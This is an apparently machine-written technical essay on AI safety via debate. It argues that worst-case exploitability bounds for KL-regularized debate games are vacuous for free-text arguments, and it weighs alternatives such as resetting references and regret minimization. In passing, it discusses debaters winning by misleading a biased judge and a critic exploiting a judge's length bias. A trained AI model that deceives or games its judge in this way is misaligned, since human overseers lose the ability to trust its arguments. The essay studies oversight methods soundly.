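# Why worst-case regularization bounds say nothing about debates in free text, and what can replace them

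## Debate games, penalties for leaving a reference policy, and exploitability

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two models argue against each other, a judge picks the winner, and training pushes each model towards whatever wins. The hope is that honest argument will be the winning strategy.

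Language model training often penalizes a model for moving away from a fixed reference model. In a debate, this penalty changes the game the models are playing, so it may change which arguments win. A standard bound limits the resulting exploitability to the strength of the penalty times the logarithm of the number of possible actions. When the actions are passages of free text, there are so many of them that the bound is too large to be informative.

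### The debate game

In the 2018 proposal, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each agent maximizes its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Training uses self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself.

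Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of vacation. One agent recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, which each side has steered towards the other's weakest point, rather than every consideration that bears on the choice.

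The case for debate rests on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game, and that self-play can at least approximately find such an equilibrium. Their evidence was limited. A classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false label beforehand, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. Both players chose pixels using tree search and wrote no text.

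Later versions use language models as both players. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes pretrained models that learn by self-play to win the zero-sum game a debate protocol defines. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a weaker, frozen model votes eight times on whether the generator wins. The generator's reward is the share r of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. These payoffs sum to one instead of zero, which leaves the equilibria unchanged.

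### Policies, equilibria and exploitability

The first player is the proposer and the second is the critic. The proposer's payoff, u, is a number from 0 to 1 that the critic wants to make small. Each player's policy, x for the proposer and y for the critic, is a probability distribution over the texts that player may produce. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) also treats a whole response as a single action, with a payoff equal to the probability that a human prefers it to the opponent's response. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does the same for debate, with each sentence of a given length as one action.

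To define the terms, suppose the proposer can write an honest or a misleading argument, and the critic can write a specific rebuttal or a generic reply. The entries below are invented probabilities that the judge sides with the proposer.

| | Critic: rebuttal | Critic: generic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer: honest | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Proposer: misleading | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The critic does better with a rebuttal than with a generic reply, whatever the proposer writes. Against a rebuttal, the proposer gets 0.6 for the honest argument and 0.2 for the misleading one. The honest argument and the rebuttal therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and the value of the game is 0.6. If the critic gives a generic reply instead, the proposer gets slightly more for the misleading argument than for the honest one.

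Exploitability, also called the duality gap, measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. It is the total that the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's current policies:

gap(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

If both players in the example choose by tossing a fair coin, the average payoff is 0.625. The proposer could raise it to 0.7 by always being honest, and the critic could lower it to 0.4 by always rebutting. The gap between these two values is 0.3, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

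Much of the literature uses "exploitability" for a slightly different quantity. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) count the penalties as part of the payoff when computing the gap, so it is zero at the penalized equilibrium by construction. To measure how the penalty affects exploitability, we have to compute the gap without it, because an opponent looking for weaknesses in a finished proposer faces no penalty.

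Two more quantities describe policies without reference to payoffs. The entropy of a policy, H(x) = −Σ x(a) log x(a), measures how spread out it is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin toss between two texts has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69 nats; a 90–10 split has 0.33; a policy that always writes the same text has none. The KL divergence measures how far one policy has moved from another:

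KL(x‖p) = Σ x(a) log( x(a) / p(a) )

This divergence is the expected log-ratio of x to p over texts drawn from x. If p produces the honest text half the time and x always produces it, the divergence is log 2 again. If p produces it only 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If p never produces it, the divergence is infinite, which is why Zhang and colleagues consider only policies that produce texts the reference can also produce.

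### The penalized game

Let p be the proposer's reference policy and q the critic's. In language-model work the reference is typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalized game replaces u with

u(x, y) − τ KL(x‖p) + τ KL(y‖q),

which the proposer maximizes and the critic minimizes. Each player thus pays τ, the regularization strength, for every nat of divergence from its own reference. Many papers on language models write β for this number, and Zhang and colleagues write 1/η.

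The best policy against a fixed critic follows from a short calculation. The proposer maximizes Σ x(a) [ u(a, y) − τ log( x(a)/p(a) ) ] over policies whose probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to x(a) must be the same for every text a, so u(a, y) − τ log( x(a)/p(a) ) is constant across texts. Solving for x(a), and doing the same for the critic with the sign reversed, gives the two conditions that define the regularized equilibrium (x_τ, y_τ):

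x_τ(a) ∝ p(a) · exp( u(a, y_τ)/τ )

y_τ(b) ∝ q(b) · exp( −u(x_τ, b)/τ )

Each player multiplies its reference policy's probability for each text by exp(payoff/τ), where τ is the penalty weight, and then normalizes, which gives a softmax. At τ = 0.01, a payoff advantage of 0.1 multiplies a text's odds relative to another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Each player's payoffs depend on the other's strategy, so an algorithm has to solve for both strategies together.

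When the reference is uniform over N texts, KL(x‖p) equals log N − H(x), so the penalty rewards entropy. The solution is then the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, describe it as arising when players' payoffs carry random noise, so that players are more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions. Some papers, such as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), use the name for any reference policy.

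Solving the two conditions numerically for the example game shows what the penalty does. The critic's reference is a fair coin toss throughout.

| Honest share in the proposer's reference | τ | Honest share at equilibrium | Rebuttal share at equilibrium | Exploitability without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 55% | 60% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 97% | 90% | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | below 10⁻⁹ |
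| 1% | 0.1 | 35% | 99% | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | below 10⁻⁹ |

At τ = 0.1, a proposer whose reference policy rarely writes the honest text mostly keeps misleading, even though the critic rebuts it nearly every time. Full honesty would incur a penalty of 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, more than the 0.4 that honesty gains against a rebuttal. The damage therefore depends on the reference policy as well as on τ.

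### What the penalty is for

One reason to use the penalty despite this drawback is that it can stabilize training. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both agents learn honesty, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to whichever agent starts lying again. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge. Cycling does occur in zero-sum games, and Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* that simple gradient play without a penalty diverges or cycles at any fixed step size. They prove that a penalized method converges exponentially fast to the regularized equilibrium, including when the reference is not uniform. The proof covers an idealized algorithm with exact feedback, which is very different from fine-tuning a language model.

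The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Without it, the payoff is linear in each player's policy, so policies often tie. Ties would be everywhere in a debate, since many phrasings of the same argument should win equally often. The KL terms make each player's objective strictly concave in that player's own policy, which leaves only one equilibrium, as Munos and colleagues show for their preference game.

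Another reason for the penalty, given in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), is to keep the policy from drifting away from a reference distribution that people trust. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives a more specific reason. A learned model of human preferences is accurate only near the data it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from that data gets scores that mean little. A learned judge has the same weakness. The penalty also pulls the policy towards honesty if the developers are right that the reference already argues honestly, but it pulls the other way if they are wrong, as the 1% row of the table shows.

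In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) measured how the reference policy affects self-play in Kuhn poker and several small matrix games, where exact solutions are available. When the reference started at a chosen equilibrium, self-play ended very close to that equilibrium, with exploitability near zero. A fixed reference outside the set of equilibria left exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25. These figures do not carry over to debate, because they come from a single author's tests on tiny games with a penalty strength of 0.5. But a language model that has never trained for debate is unlikely to be an equilibrium of the debate game, so using it as a fixed reference probably corresponds to the second case.

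### What low exploitability would establish

The bound is meant to support an inference from low exploitability to a cheap penalty. Suppose an honest policy x* is part of a Nash equilibrium of the debate game with value v, so that it earns at least v against every critic. Suppose also that the regularized equilibrium has exploitability of at most ε. Against y_τ the honest policy earns v or more, so the best reply to y_τ does too. The definition of the gap then gives

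min over y′ of u(x_τ, y′) ≥ v − ε.

The trained proposer's payoff is at most ε below what honest play guarantees, even against the worst possible critic. If ε is small, the penalty has reduced the proposer's guaranteed payoff only slightly.

That conclusion is about winning, and the judge decides who wins. If one entry in the example changed so that the judge sided with the misleading argument 70% of the time even after a rebuttal, misleading would be the proposer's better choice against either reply. A proposer that always misleads, paired with a critic that rebuts, would then have zero exploitability. If that entry were 0.58, honesty would be the equilibrium again, but a proposer that never tells the truth would be exploitable by only 0.02. Low exploitability therefore rules out dishonesty only if the judge penalizes dishonesty by more than that exploitability.

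Irving and colleagues wrote that judges may side with whatever they already believed. They called the hope that nearly optimal play stays honest "far from a solid argument". Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in preliminary runs without word limits, where the critic won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. The premise that honest play is an equilibrium therefore needs separate evidence, because no bound on exploitability establishes it.

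### Vacuous bounds and the standard example

Exploitability is the difference between two achievable payoffs, so it cannot exceed 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A bound of 1 or more is therefore vacuous, because it holds for every pair of policies, even if both players type at random. Whether a bound is vacuous depends partly on the information it uses. A worst-case bound holds for every payoff matrix of a given size, so it depends only on τ and the number of actions. An instance-dependent bound also uses properties of the particular game or policies, such as an entropy or a measured divergence.

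As a standard example, suppose each player writes one text of 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, from a vocabulary of 128,000. Each player then has 128,000^1,000 possible actions. Payoffs run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.01, so the penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference policy is a hundredth of the payoff for a win. Cen and colleagues use the same τ in a demonstration on random games with only 100 actions per player.

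The two players write at the same time, a variant that Irving and colleagues mention as a way to remove any advantage from moving first. The game is then a table of payoffs, with one row for each text the proposer might write and one column for each text the critic might write. If the critic reads the proposer's text before replying, the conversion that Sokota and colleagues describe still reduces the game to a table. Each column is then a rule that assigns a reply to every text the proposer might write, and there are vastly more such rules than texts.

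## How the worst-case bound is derived

The worst-case bound follows from the softmax form of the regularized equilibrium. The derivation starts from an exact formula, and the size of the action set enters only at the end, when we discard some terms and take the worst case over the rest.

### The exact gain from a deviation

Hold the critic at y_τ and suppose the proposer switches from x_τ to some other policy x′. To find how much this gains in the original payoff, start from the equilibrium condition x_τ(a) = p(a) · exp( u(a, y_τ)/τ ) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the payoff gives

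u(a, y_τ) = τ log( x_τ(a)/p(a) ) + τ log Z.

Now average both sides over texts drawn from x′. The log-ratio of x_τ to p equals the log-ratio of x′ to p minus the log-ratio of x′ to x_τ, and each of these averages to a KL divergence:

u(x′, y_τ) = τ KL(x′‖p) − τ KL(x′‖x_τ) + τ log Z.

If x′ is x_τ itself, the middle term is zero and the payoff is τ KL(x_τ‖p) + τ log Z. Subtracting this from the line above removes Z and leaves the deviation identity:

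u(x′, y_τ) − u(x_τ, y_τ) = τ [ KL(x′‖p) − KL(x′‖x_τ) − KL(x_τ‖p) ].

This is an equality, and it holds for every x′ that produces only texts p can also produce. Zhang and colleagues prove an equivalent result, that a player who uses x′ instead of the best penalized reply x_τ loses exactly τ KL(x′‖x_τ) in the penalized game. Adding back the penalties that x′ and x_τ incur gives the identity above.

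The critic's gain from switching to y′ has the same form:

u(x_τ, y_τ) − u(x_τ, y′) = τ [ KL(y′‖q) − KL(y′‖y_τ) − KL(y_τ‖q) ].

### From the identity to the bound

Exploitability is the sum of the two players' largest gains. KL divergences are never negative, so dropping the two subtracted terms from each identity can only make the right-hand side larger:

gap(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ τ [ max over x′ of KL(x′‖p) + max over y′ of KL(y′‖q) ].

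The divergence from p is largest for a policy that always writes the text p considers least likely. If p gives that text probability p_min, the divergence is log(1/p_min). Writing q_min for the critic's equivalent, we get the worst-case bound for general references:

gap(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ τ [ log(1/p_min) + log(1/q_min) ].

Let A be the set of texts the proposer can write and B the set the critic can write. If both references are uniform, p_min is 1/|A| and q_min is 1/|B|, so

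gap(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ τ ( log|A| + log|B| ).

The bound is smallest when the reference policy is uniform, because the least likely of |A| texts never has a probability above 1/|A|. A language model's reference policy is far from uniform, so its worst-case bound is larger. If the reference gives some texts zero probability, the bound is infinite unless we consider only deviations that the reference could produce. That restricted bound doesn't cover an opponent who writes something else.

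The gain given by the identity can never exceed 1, the largest possible gain when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Because the payoff is linear in x′, some best response always writes a single text a, so we only need to check deviations of that form. Their gain is τ [ log( x_τ(a)/p(a) ) − KL(x_τ‖p) ]. The softmax can raise a text's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), so the log-ratio is at most 1/τ and the gain is at most 1. Dropping KL(x′‖x_τ) from the identity replaces the log-ratio with log(1/p(a)), which has no upper limit.

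Keeping some of the discarded information gives tighter bounds. If the reference is uniform and we keep KL(x_τ‖p), then log|A| − KL(x_τ‖p) equals the entropy H(x_τ), so the bound depends on a measure of how many texts the trained policy uses instead of the number available. We can also evaluate the identity at one deviation of interest, such as the honest policy x*, instead of taking the maximum. Its possible gain is at most τ KL(x*‖p), which doesn't involve the least likely text. Both alternatives require information about particular policies, whereas the worst-case bound requires only τ and the references.

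### A two-text example

Suppose the proposer can write one honest text, which scores 0.8, or one dishonest text, which scores 0.5, whatever the critic does. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the odds in favour of honesty are e^(0.3/0.1) = e³, or about 20 to 1. The proposer is therefore honest with probability 0.953, and its expected score is 0.047 × 0.3 = 0.014 lower than if it were always honest.

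The table applies the identity to the switch to full honesty, first with the uniform reference and then with a reference that produces the honest text only 1% of the time.

| | Uniform reference | 1% honest reference |
|---|---|---|
| Honest share at equilibrium | 0.953 | 0.169 |
| KL(x′‖p) | 0.693 | 4.605 |
| KL(x′‖x_τ) | 0.049 | 1.780 |
| KL(x_τ‖p) | 0.502 | 0.331 |
| True loss, from the identity | 0.014 | 0.249 |
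| Proposer's part of the bound | 0.069 | 0.461 |

With the uniform reference, the bound is about five times the true loss, mostly because it does not account for x_τ having already moved far from p. With the 1% reference, it is less than twice the true loss. These results do not establish how close the bound can come to the true loss in larger games.

The critic gains nothing in this example because its replies don't matter, but the worst-case bound doesn't account for this. If the critic also had two texts and a uniform reference, the bound on total exploitability would double to 0.139.

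### Why the logarithm looks harmless in small games

Cen and colleagues use a result of this kind to compute approximate Nash equilibria. They want an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies with exploitability of at most ε, and they set

τ = (ε/4) / ( log|A| + log|B| ).

This choice of τ keeps the penalized payoff within ε/4 of the original payoff for every pair of policies. Exploitability compares two payoffs, so removing the penalties adds at most ε/2. Their algorithm runs until exploitability in the penalized game is also at most ε/2, so exploitability in the original game is at most ε. The argument is slightly conservative, because the deviation identity shows that this τ leaves exploitability of at most ε/4 at the exact regularized equilibrium.

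They describe their convergence rates as "nearly dimension-free". The number of iterations needed to approximate the regularized equilibrium depends on the number of actions only through the logarithm of a logarithm. Reaching an ε-Nash equilibrium takes a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, one of which arises because τ must shrink as the action sets grow.

The description is fair for the games tested in the paper. With 100 actions per player, log|A| + log|B| is 9.2, so ε = 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.0027. With a million actions per player, the sum is 27.6 and τ has to be about 0.0009. Having ten thousand times as many actions therefore reduces the required τ only by a factor of three. In the paper's demonstration at τ = 0.01, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so the worst-case bound is 0.092, while exploitability could be as high as 2. For free text, however,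 the logarithm grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a factor that hardly matters in these games can become the dominant one.

The rates also count iterations, not computation. In each iteration, every player receives the exact expected payoff of each of its actions and updates the probability of each, which is infeasible when the actions are all possible passages of text.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, study players who see only the payoffs of the actions they actually take. That is closer to debate training, where the judge scores only the arguments the models wrote. Write gap_τ for exploitability when the penalties count as part of the payoff, and m for the larger number of actions. Their starting point is an inequality for entropy penalties that holds for every pair of policies, including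 those of players still in training:

gap(x, y) ≤ gap_τ(x, y) + 2τ log m.

They call the last term "smoothing bias" and report numerical experiments in which it cannot, in general, be removed. More training reduces gap_τ but does not change the bias.

Reducing τ shrinks the bias but makes learning harder. A softmax player with a small τ almost never tries actions that currently look bad, so it learns little about them. Chen and colleagues' guarantee depends on the smallest probability any action can have. For 100 actions and ε = 0.1, their lower limit on that probability is about 10⁻¹⁶². The amount of play their guarantee requires grows exponentially in 1/ε.

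They fix this by making each player mix some uniformly random actions into its policy. For a fixed number of actions, m, the required amount of play then grows only as roughly the eighth power of 1/ε. But the new bound contains the term 18τm, which is proportional to m rather than to its logarithm. This is a reasonable trade in a game with a few dozen moves, but not for text, where even the logarithm of m is large.

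### When the players take turns

If the critic reads the proposer's text before replying, converting the game to a table turns each of the critic's actions into a rule that assigns a reply to every text the proposer could write. With 100 possible texts per player, the critic has 100^100 rules, so the logarithm of its number of actions is 460 instead of 4.6. At τ = 0.01, the critic's part of the bound alone would be 4.6, which makes the bound vacuous.

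Applying the penalty token by token avoids this. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before. The penalty for a whole debate is therefore the sum of the penalties along the path the conversation takes, and replies to openings that never occur add nothing to it. Applying the penalty this way also changes the game's solution. Sokota and colleagues note that softening each decision separately generally gives a different equilibrium from softening the choice among whole strategies.

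When the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, a change in the proposer's opening puts the critic in a different situation, where it may have to move further from its reference. In the zero-sum penalized game, the critic's penalty counts in the proposer's favour, so the proposer has a reason to choose openings that the critic can answer only by moving far from its reference, even if the judge will reject those openings.

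Let K_x(x, y) be the proposer's expected total penalty along the path, in nats, and K_y(x, y) the critic's. At equilibrium, no deviation improves the proposer's penalized payoff. Rearranging that condition gives

u(x′, y_τ) − u(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ τ [ K_x(x′, y_τ) − K_x(x_τ, y_τ) ] + τ [ K_y(x_τ, y_τ) − K_y(x′, y_τ) ].

The second bracket, which is new, raises the worst-case bound on the proposer's gain from τ log|A| to τ(log|A| + log|B|), where |A| and |B| now count the texts that the proposer and the critic, respectively, can write over the whole debate. If |A| = |B|, the bound doubles.

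An invented example shows that the effect can occur. The proposer chooses between a bold claim and a modest one, and its reference is uniform over the two. The modest claim scores 0.3 whatever the critic replies. The bold claim scores 1 unless the critic gives the one reply in 100 that refutes it, in which case it scores 0. The critic's reference is uniform over the 100 replies, and τ is 0.1. The critic gives the refutation 99.6% of the time, so the bold claim's average score from the judge is almost 0. But the critic incurs a penalty of about 0.46 for doing so, which raises the bold claim's value to the proposer in the penalized game to 0.46. The proposer therefore makes the bold claim 83% of the time, and its average score from the judge is 0.246 lower than if it always made the modest claim. The logarithmic term for the proposer's own two options would have allowed a loss of only 0.1 ×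 log 2 = 0.069.

However, total exploitability does not double. The proposer's inequality contains +K_y(x_τ, y_τ) and −K_x(x_τ, y_τ), and the critic's contains the same two terms with opposite signs. These terms cancel when we add the inequalities, so the total is still at most τ(log|A| + log|B|). The doubling does matter for how much the trained proposer alone gives up.

Developers can avoid the problem by penalizing each model only for its own divergence and not rewarding it for the other's. In the example, the proposer would then make the bold claim 5% of the time and lose 0.015. But the penalized game is no longer zero-sum, so convergence proofs for zero-sum games don't directly apply.

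Cen and colleagues also treat games with many steps, where later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The penalties then change the value of a pair of policies by at most τ(log|A| + log|B|)/(1 − γ), where |A| and |B| count the actions at a single step. The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective number of steps. Their players collect a reward at every step, so the range of possible payoffs grows by the same factor, and the bound doesn't get worse relative to that range in longer games. A debate gives a reward only once, when the judge decides, so its penalties can keep growing with every token while the payoff stays between 0 and 1.

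### What the 2026 papers guarantee

Two 2026 papers on games with KL penalties prove that players can learn from little data, but both measure success by gap_τ, which can be zero for policies that are easy to exploit in the original game.

Zhang and colleagues fit a payoff function by least squares to a fixed set of n scored pairs of responses, then solve the penalized game with the fitted payoffs. The data must cover the equilibrium policies and every case in which one player deviates while the other stays at equilibrium. Under that condition, gap_τ falls in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of earlier work. The rate is faster because the penalty makes each player's best response change smoothly with the payoffs, so the gap depends on the square of the estimation error.

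The constant in front depends strongly on the penalty, growing as η + η³, where η = 1/τ. At τ = 0.01 that sum is about a million, and halving τ makes it roughly eight times larger.

We can convert their result into a guarantee for the original game by adding the worst-case term. Let L = log(1/p_min) + log(1/q_min). The general-reference version of Chen and colleagues' inequality is gap ≤ gap_τ + τL, so to reach exploitability ε, we set τ to about ε/(2L) and make gap_τ at most ε/2. Substituting this τ into the η³ term makes the required n proportional to L³/ε⁴. A method with a 1/√n rate in the original game needs n proportional to 1/ε², so the advantage of the faster rate disappears on this route. A sharper analysis might recover some of it, but either way the L³ factor remains a serious problem for text.

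*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* extends the 1/n rate to games with H steps and a penalty at each step. The result depends on the reference policy through α, the smallest positive probability that policy gives to any action, and log(1/α) affects the scale of the penalized values. The paper does not convert its result back to the original game without the penalty, so log(1/α) does not appear as a bound on exploitability in that game.

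The main theorem also has a side condition that is hard to satisfy. As printed, it rearranges to η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²). If the reference policy ever randomizes between two or more actions, α is at most one half, so log(1/α) is at least 0.69, but the right-hand side is at most 0.25. The condition may contain a mistake that the proof doesn't need. As it stands, the theorem applies only to reference policies that never randomize, which excludes any language model that samples its text.

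## How large the logarithm is for free text

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible texts of L tokens, and the logarithm of that number is L ln V. Including every shorter text would add less than 0.0001 to the logarithm for the vocabularies that language models use.

Each token therefore adds ln V nats, which is 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 11.8 for 128,000 and 12.5 for 256,000. The length of the text matters much more than the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the length doubles the logarithm, while multiplying the vocabulary by eight raises it by only a fifth.

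In the standard example, each player's logarithm is 1,000 × 11.76 = 11,760 nats, so the two sum to 23,520. Multiplying by τ = 0.01 gives a bound of 235 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The smaller vocabulary would give 207 and the larger one 249.

Counting characters instead of tokens gives a similar figure. A thousand tokens is roughly 4,000 characters of English. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows 27^4,000 strings of that length, and the logarithm of that number is about 13,200.

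These figures assume uniform references, which give the smallest possible worst-case bound. If the reference instead gives its least likely token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at every step, log(1/p_min) is 23 nats per token and the bound rises to 461.

### Where the bound becomes vacuous

With a vocabulary of 128,000 and τ = 0.01, each additional token per player adds 0.235 to the bound. The bound is 0.94 at four tokens per player and 1.18 at five, so it is informative only if each player writes at most four tokens, which is enough for "yes" or "no" but not for an argument.

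The table gives the bound for other lengths and penalty strengths.

| Tokens per player | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.94 | 0.094 |
| 40 | 94 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 2,352 | 235 | 24 |
| 31,000 | 72,911 | 7,291 | 729 |

The last row represents a model that writes 30,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 1,000-token argument. The judge never sees the reasoning, but its tokens still count towards L if the penalty covers them. Developers could penalize only the visible argument, which would bring the bound back to 235 at τ = 0.01, but the penalty would then not keep the reasoning close to the reference.

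### Counting whole strategies

The critic has far more possible actions if it reads the proposer's text first, because each action is then a rule that assigns a reply to every text the proposer could write. There are |B|^|A| such rules, so the logarithm is |A| ln|B|. This grows exponentially with the length of the proposer's texts, because |A| is the number of texts the proposer could write.

Even if each player writes a single token, the critic's logarithm is 128,000 × 11.76, or about 1.5 million nats, which contributes about 15,000 to the bound at τ = 0.01. With 1,000 tokens each, the logarithm is about 10^5,111 nats. A second round makes it larger still, because the critic needs a second reply for every pair of texts the proposer could have written.

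With a penalty on each token in the conversation, the total grows only in proportion to the number of tokens written. If each player writes three texts of 1,000 tokens, the bound is 706.

### Debate as a game with 2ⁿ sentences

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, by Chen and colleagues, models debate as a game in which each player chooses among N = 2ⁿ sentences, where n is the length of the response, in the hundreds or thousands. In a talk on this work, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan gives the number of strategies as perhaps 2^1,000 and adds that this may be an underestimate. That figure is too low for long texts. It is about the number of 59-token texts in the standard vocabulary, while the standard example has about 2^16,966 texts per player.

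Hazan also points out that the game remains exponentially large even though many sentences mean the same thing. If the judge treated all paraphrases alike and each text had 10^1,000 of them, merging them would reduce each player's logarithm from 11,760 to about 9,460 nats. The bound would fall below 1 only if each player's logarithm were under 50 nats.

The algorithms in the paper instead divide the large logarithm by the number of rounds played. They aim for low external regret, the extra payoff a player would have earned over T rounds by always writing the single text that turned out best. If each player's regret is at most R, the policies averaged over the T rounds have exploitability of at most 2R/T. This follows from adding the two players' regrets, because the payoffs they actually received have opposite signs and cancel.

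Chen and colleagues give algorithms with regret of order √(T ln N). They state no constant, but taking it to be 1 gives a rough idea of the scale:

gap ≤ 2 √( ln N / T ), so T = 4 ln N / ε².

For exploitability of 0.1, this means about 277,000 rounds if N = 2^1,000 and 4.7 million in the standard example. Both numbers are large, but more rounds reduce the bound further, which they don't do with a fixed penalty.

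The difficulty lies within each round, when the player consults an oracle. This idealized procedure adds a random bonus to each text's total payoff against everything the opponent has written so far, then returns the text with the highest result. The bonus is essential because a known lower bound shows that, if the oracle returns only the exact best response, efficient algorithms cannot in general avoid regret of order √N, which is about 10^2,554 in the standard example. Chen and colleagues count each call to the oracle as one unit of time, but a language model could at best approximate it. Hazan says that the algorithm is not yet practical.

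The dependence on N remains even when only a few texts are useful. Chen and colleagues consider a game in which r texts always earn 1 and all others earn almost nothing, and they suggest that debate is similar because only some sentences are relevant to a question. Their algorithm must still find the r texts. In the standard example, with the constant again set to 1, it takes 1.2 million rounds to keep play outside those texts below about 10%.

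They also tested whether randomness helps in actual debates. Two copies of GPT-3.5 argued for opposing answers to 100 reading-comprehension questions, and a third copy judged them without seeing the passage. Adding noise to the judge's scores and sampling the debaters' text at random produced more correct verdicts than a version with neither (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because they compared three noisy versions with the same control. They also did not train the models, so the experiment does not test the regret bound.

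### Making the penalty smaller

Reducing τ lowers the worst-case bound. In the standard example, a bound of 0.1 requires τ = 0.1/23,520, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. The penalty for a policy 100 nats from its reference is then only 0.0004, compared with 1 at τ = 0.01.

This is unavoidable because, with uniform references, the worst-case bound equals the largest total penalty the two players can incur. If that total is 0.1, each player's share is at most 0.05. A player would then gain from switching to any text that raises its payoff by more than 0.05, however unlikely that text is under the reference. For other references the shares may differ, but the total cannot exceed the bound.

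Suppose a learned judge mistakenly gives the proposer a payoff 0.3 higher for one strange passage than for anything else it could write, and the reference produces that passage with probability e⁻⁵⁰. At τ = 0.01, this advantage multiplies the passage's odds by e³⁰, so the trained proposer still almost never writes it. At τ = 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, the multiplier is about e^70,000, and the proposer writes it essentially every time. The smaller penalty gives a better guarantee for the game the judge defines but no longer protects against the judge's mistakes.

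A small τ also slows training. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) restates the convergence theorem of Sokota and colleagues, in which each update divides the remaining distance to the regularized equilibrium by at least 1 + ητ. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, the theorem covers step sizes η up to τ. At η = τ, shrinking the distance by a factor of e takes about 1/τ² updates, which is 10,000 at τ = 0.01 and 55 billion at τ = 4.3 × 10⁻⁶.

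### Moving the reference

Another option is to keep τ at 0.01 and reset the references during training. In round k, the players solve the penalized game with references p_k and q_k. The equilibrium (x_k, y_k) becomes the next round's references, so p_(k+1) = x_k and q_(k+1) = y_k.

The effect on exploitability follows from the deviation identity. Applied to round k, with the last KL term dropped, it gives

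u(x′, y_k) − u(x_k, y_k) ≤ τ [ KL(x′‖p_k) − KL(x′‖p_(k+1)) ].

The term subtracted in one round is the term added in the next. When we sum over K rounds, everything between the first and last terms cancels:

Σ u(x′, y_k) − Σ u(x_k, y_k) ≤ τ [ KL(x′‖p_1) − KL(x′‖p_(K+1)) ] ≤ τ KL(x′‖p_1).

The critic's inequality has the same form. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the K policies. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by K gives

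gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ τ ( log|A| + log|B| ) / K

when the original references are uniform. Bringing the bound down from 235 to 0.1 therefore takes about 2,350 rounds, with a reset after each.

The guarantee covers the averaged policies, not the last ones. Using the average x̄ would mean storing all 2,350 models and picking one at random for each debate.

Resetting also weakens the original anchor by as much as reducing τ does. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(payoff/τ), so after K rounds

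x_K(a) ∝ p_1(a) · exp( Σ u(a, y_k) / τ ).

The sum is K times the text's average payoff against the K critics. The last policy therefore looks like the result of a single round that starts from the original reference with strength τ/K. For K = 2,350, that strength is 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, as before. At that strength, an average advantage of 0.001 multiplies a text's odds by about 10^102.

The table compares the two approaches in the standard example. The last column gives the penalty for moving 100 nats from the original reference when the strength is τ with a fixed reference or τ/K with resets.

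| Bound | τ with a fixed reference | Rounds at τ = 0.01 | Price of 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
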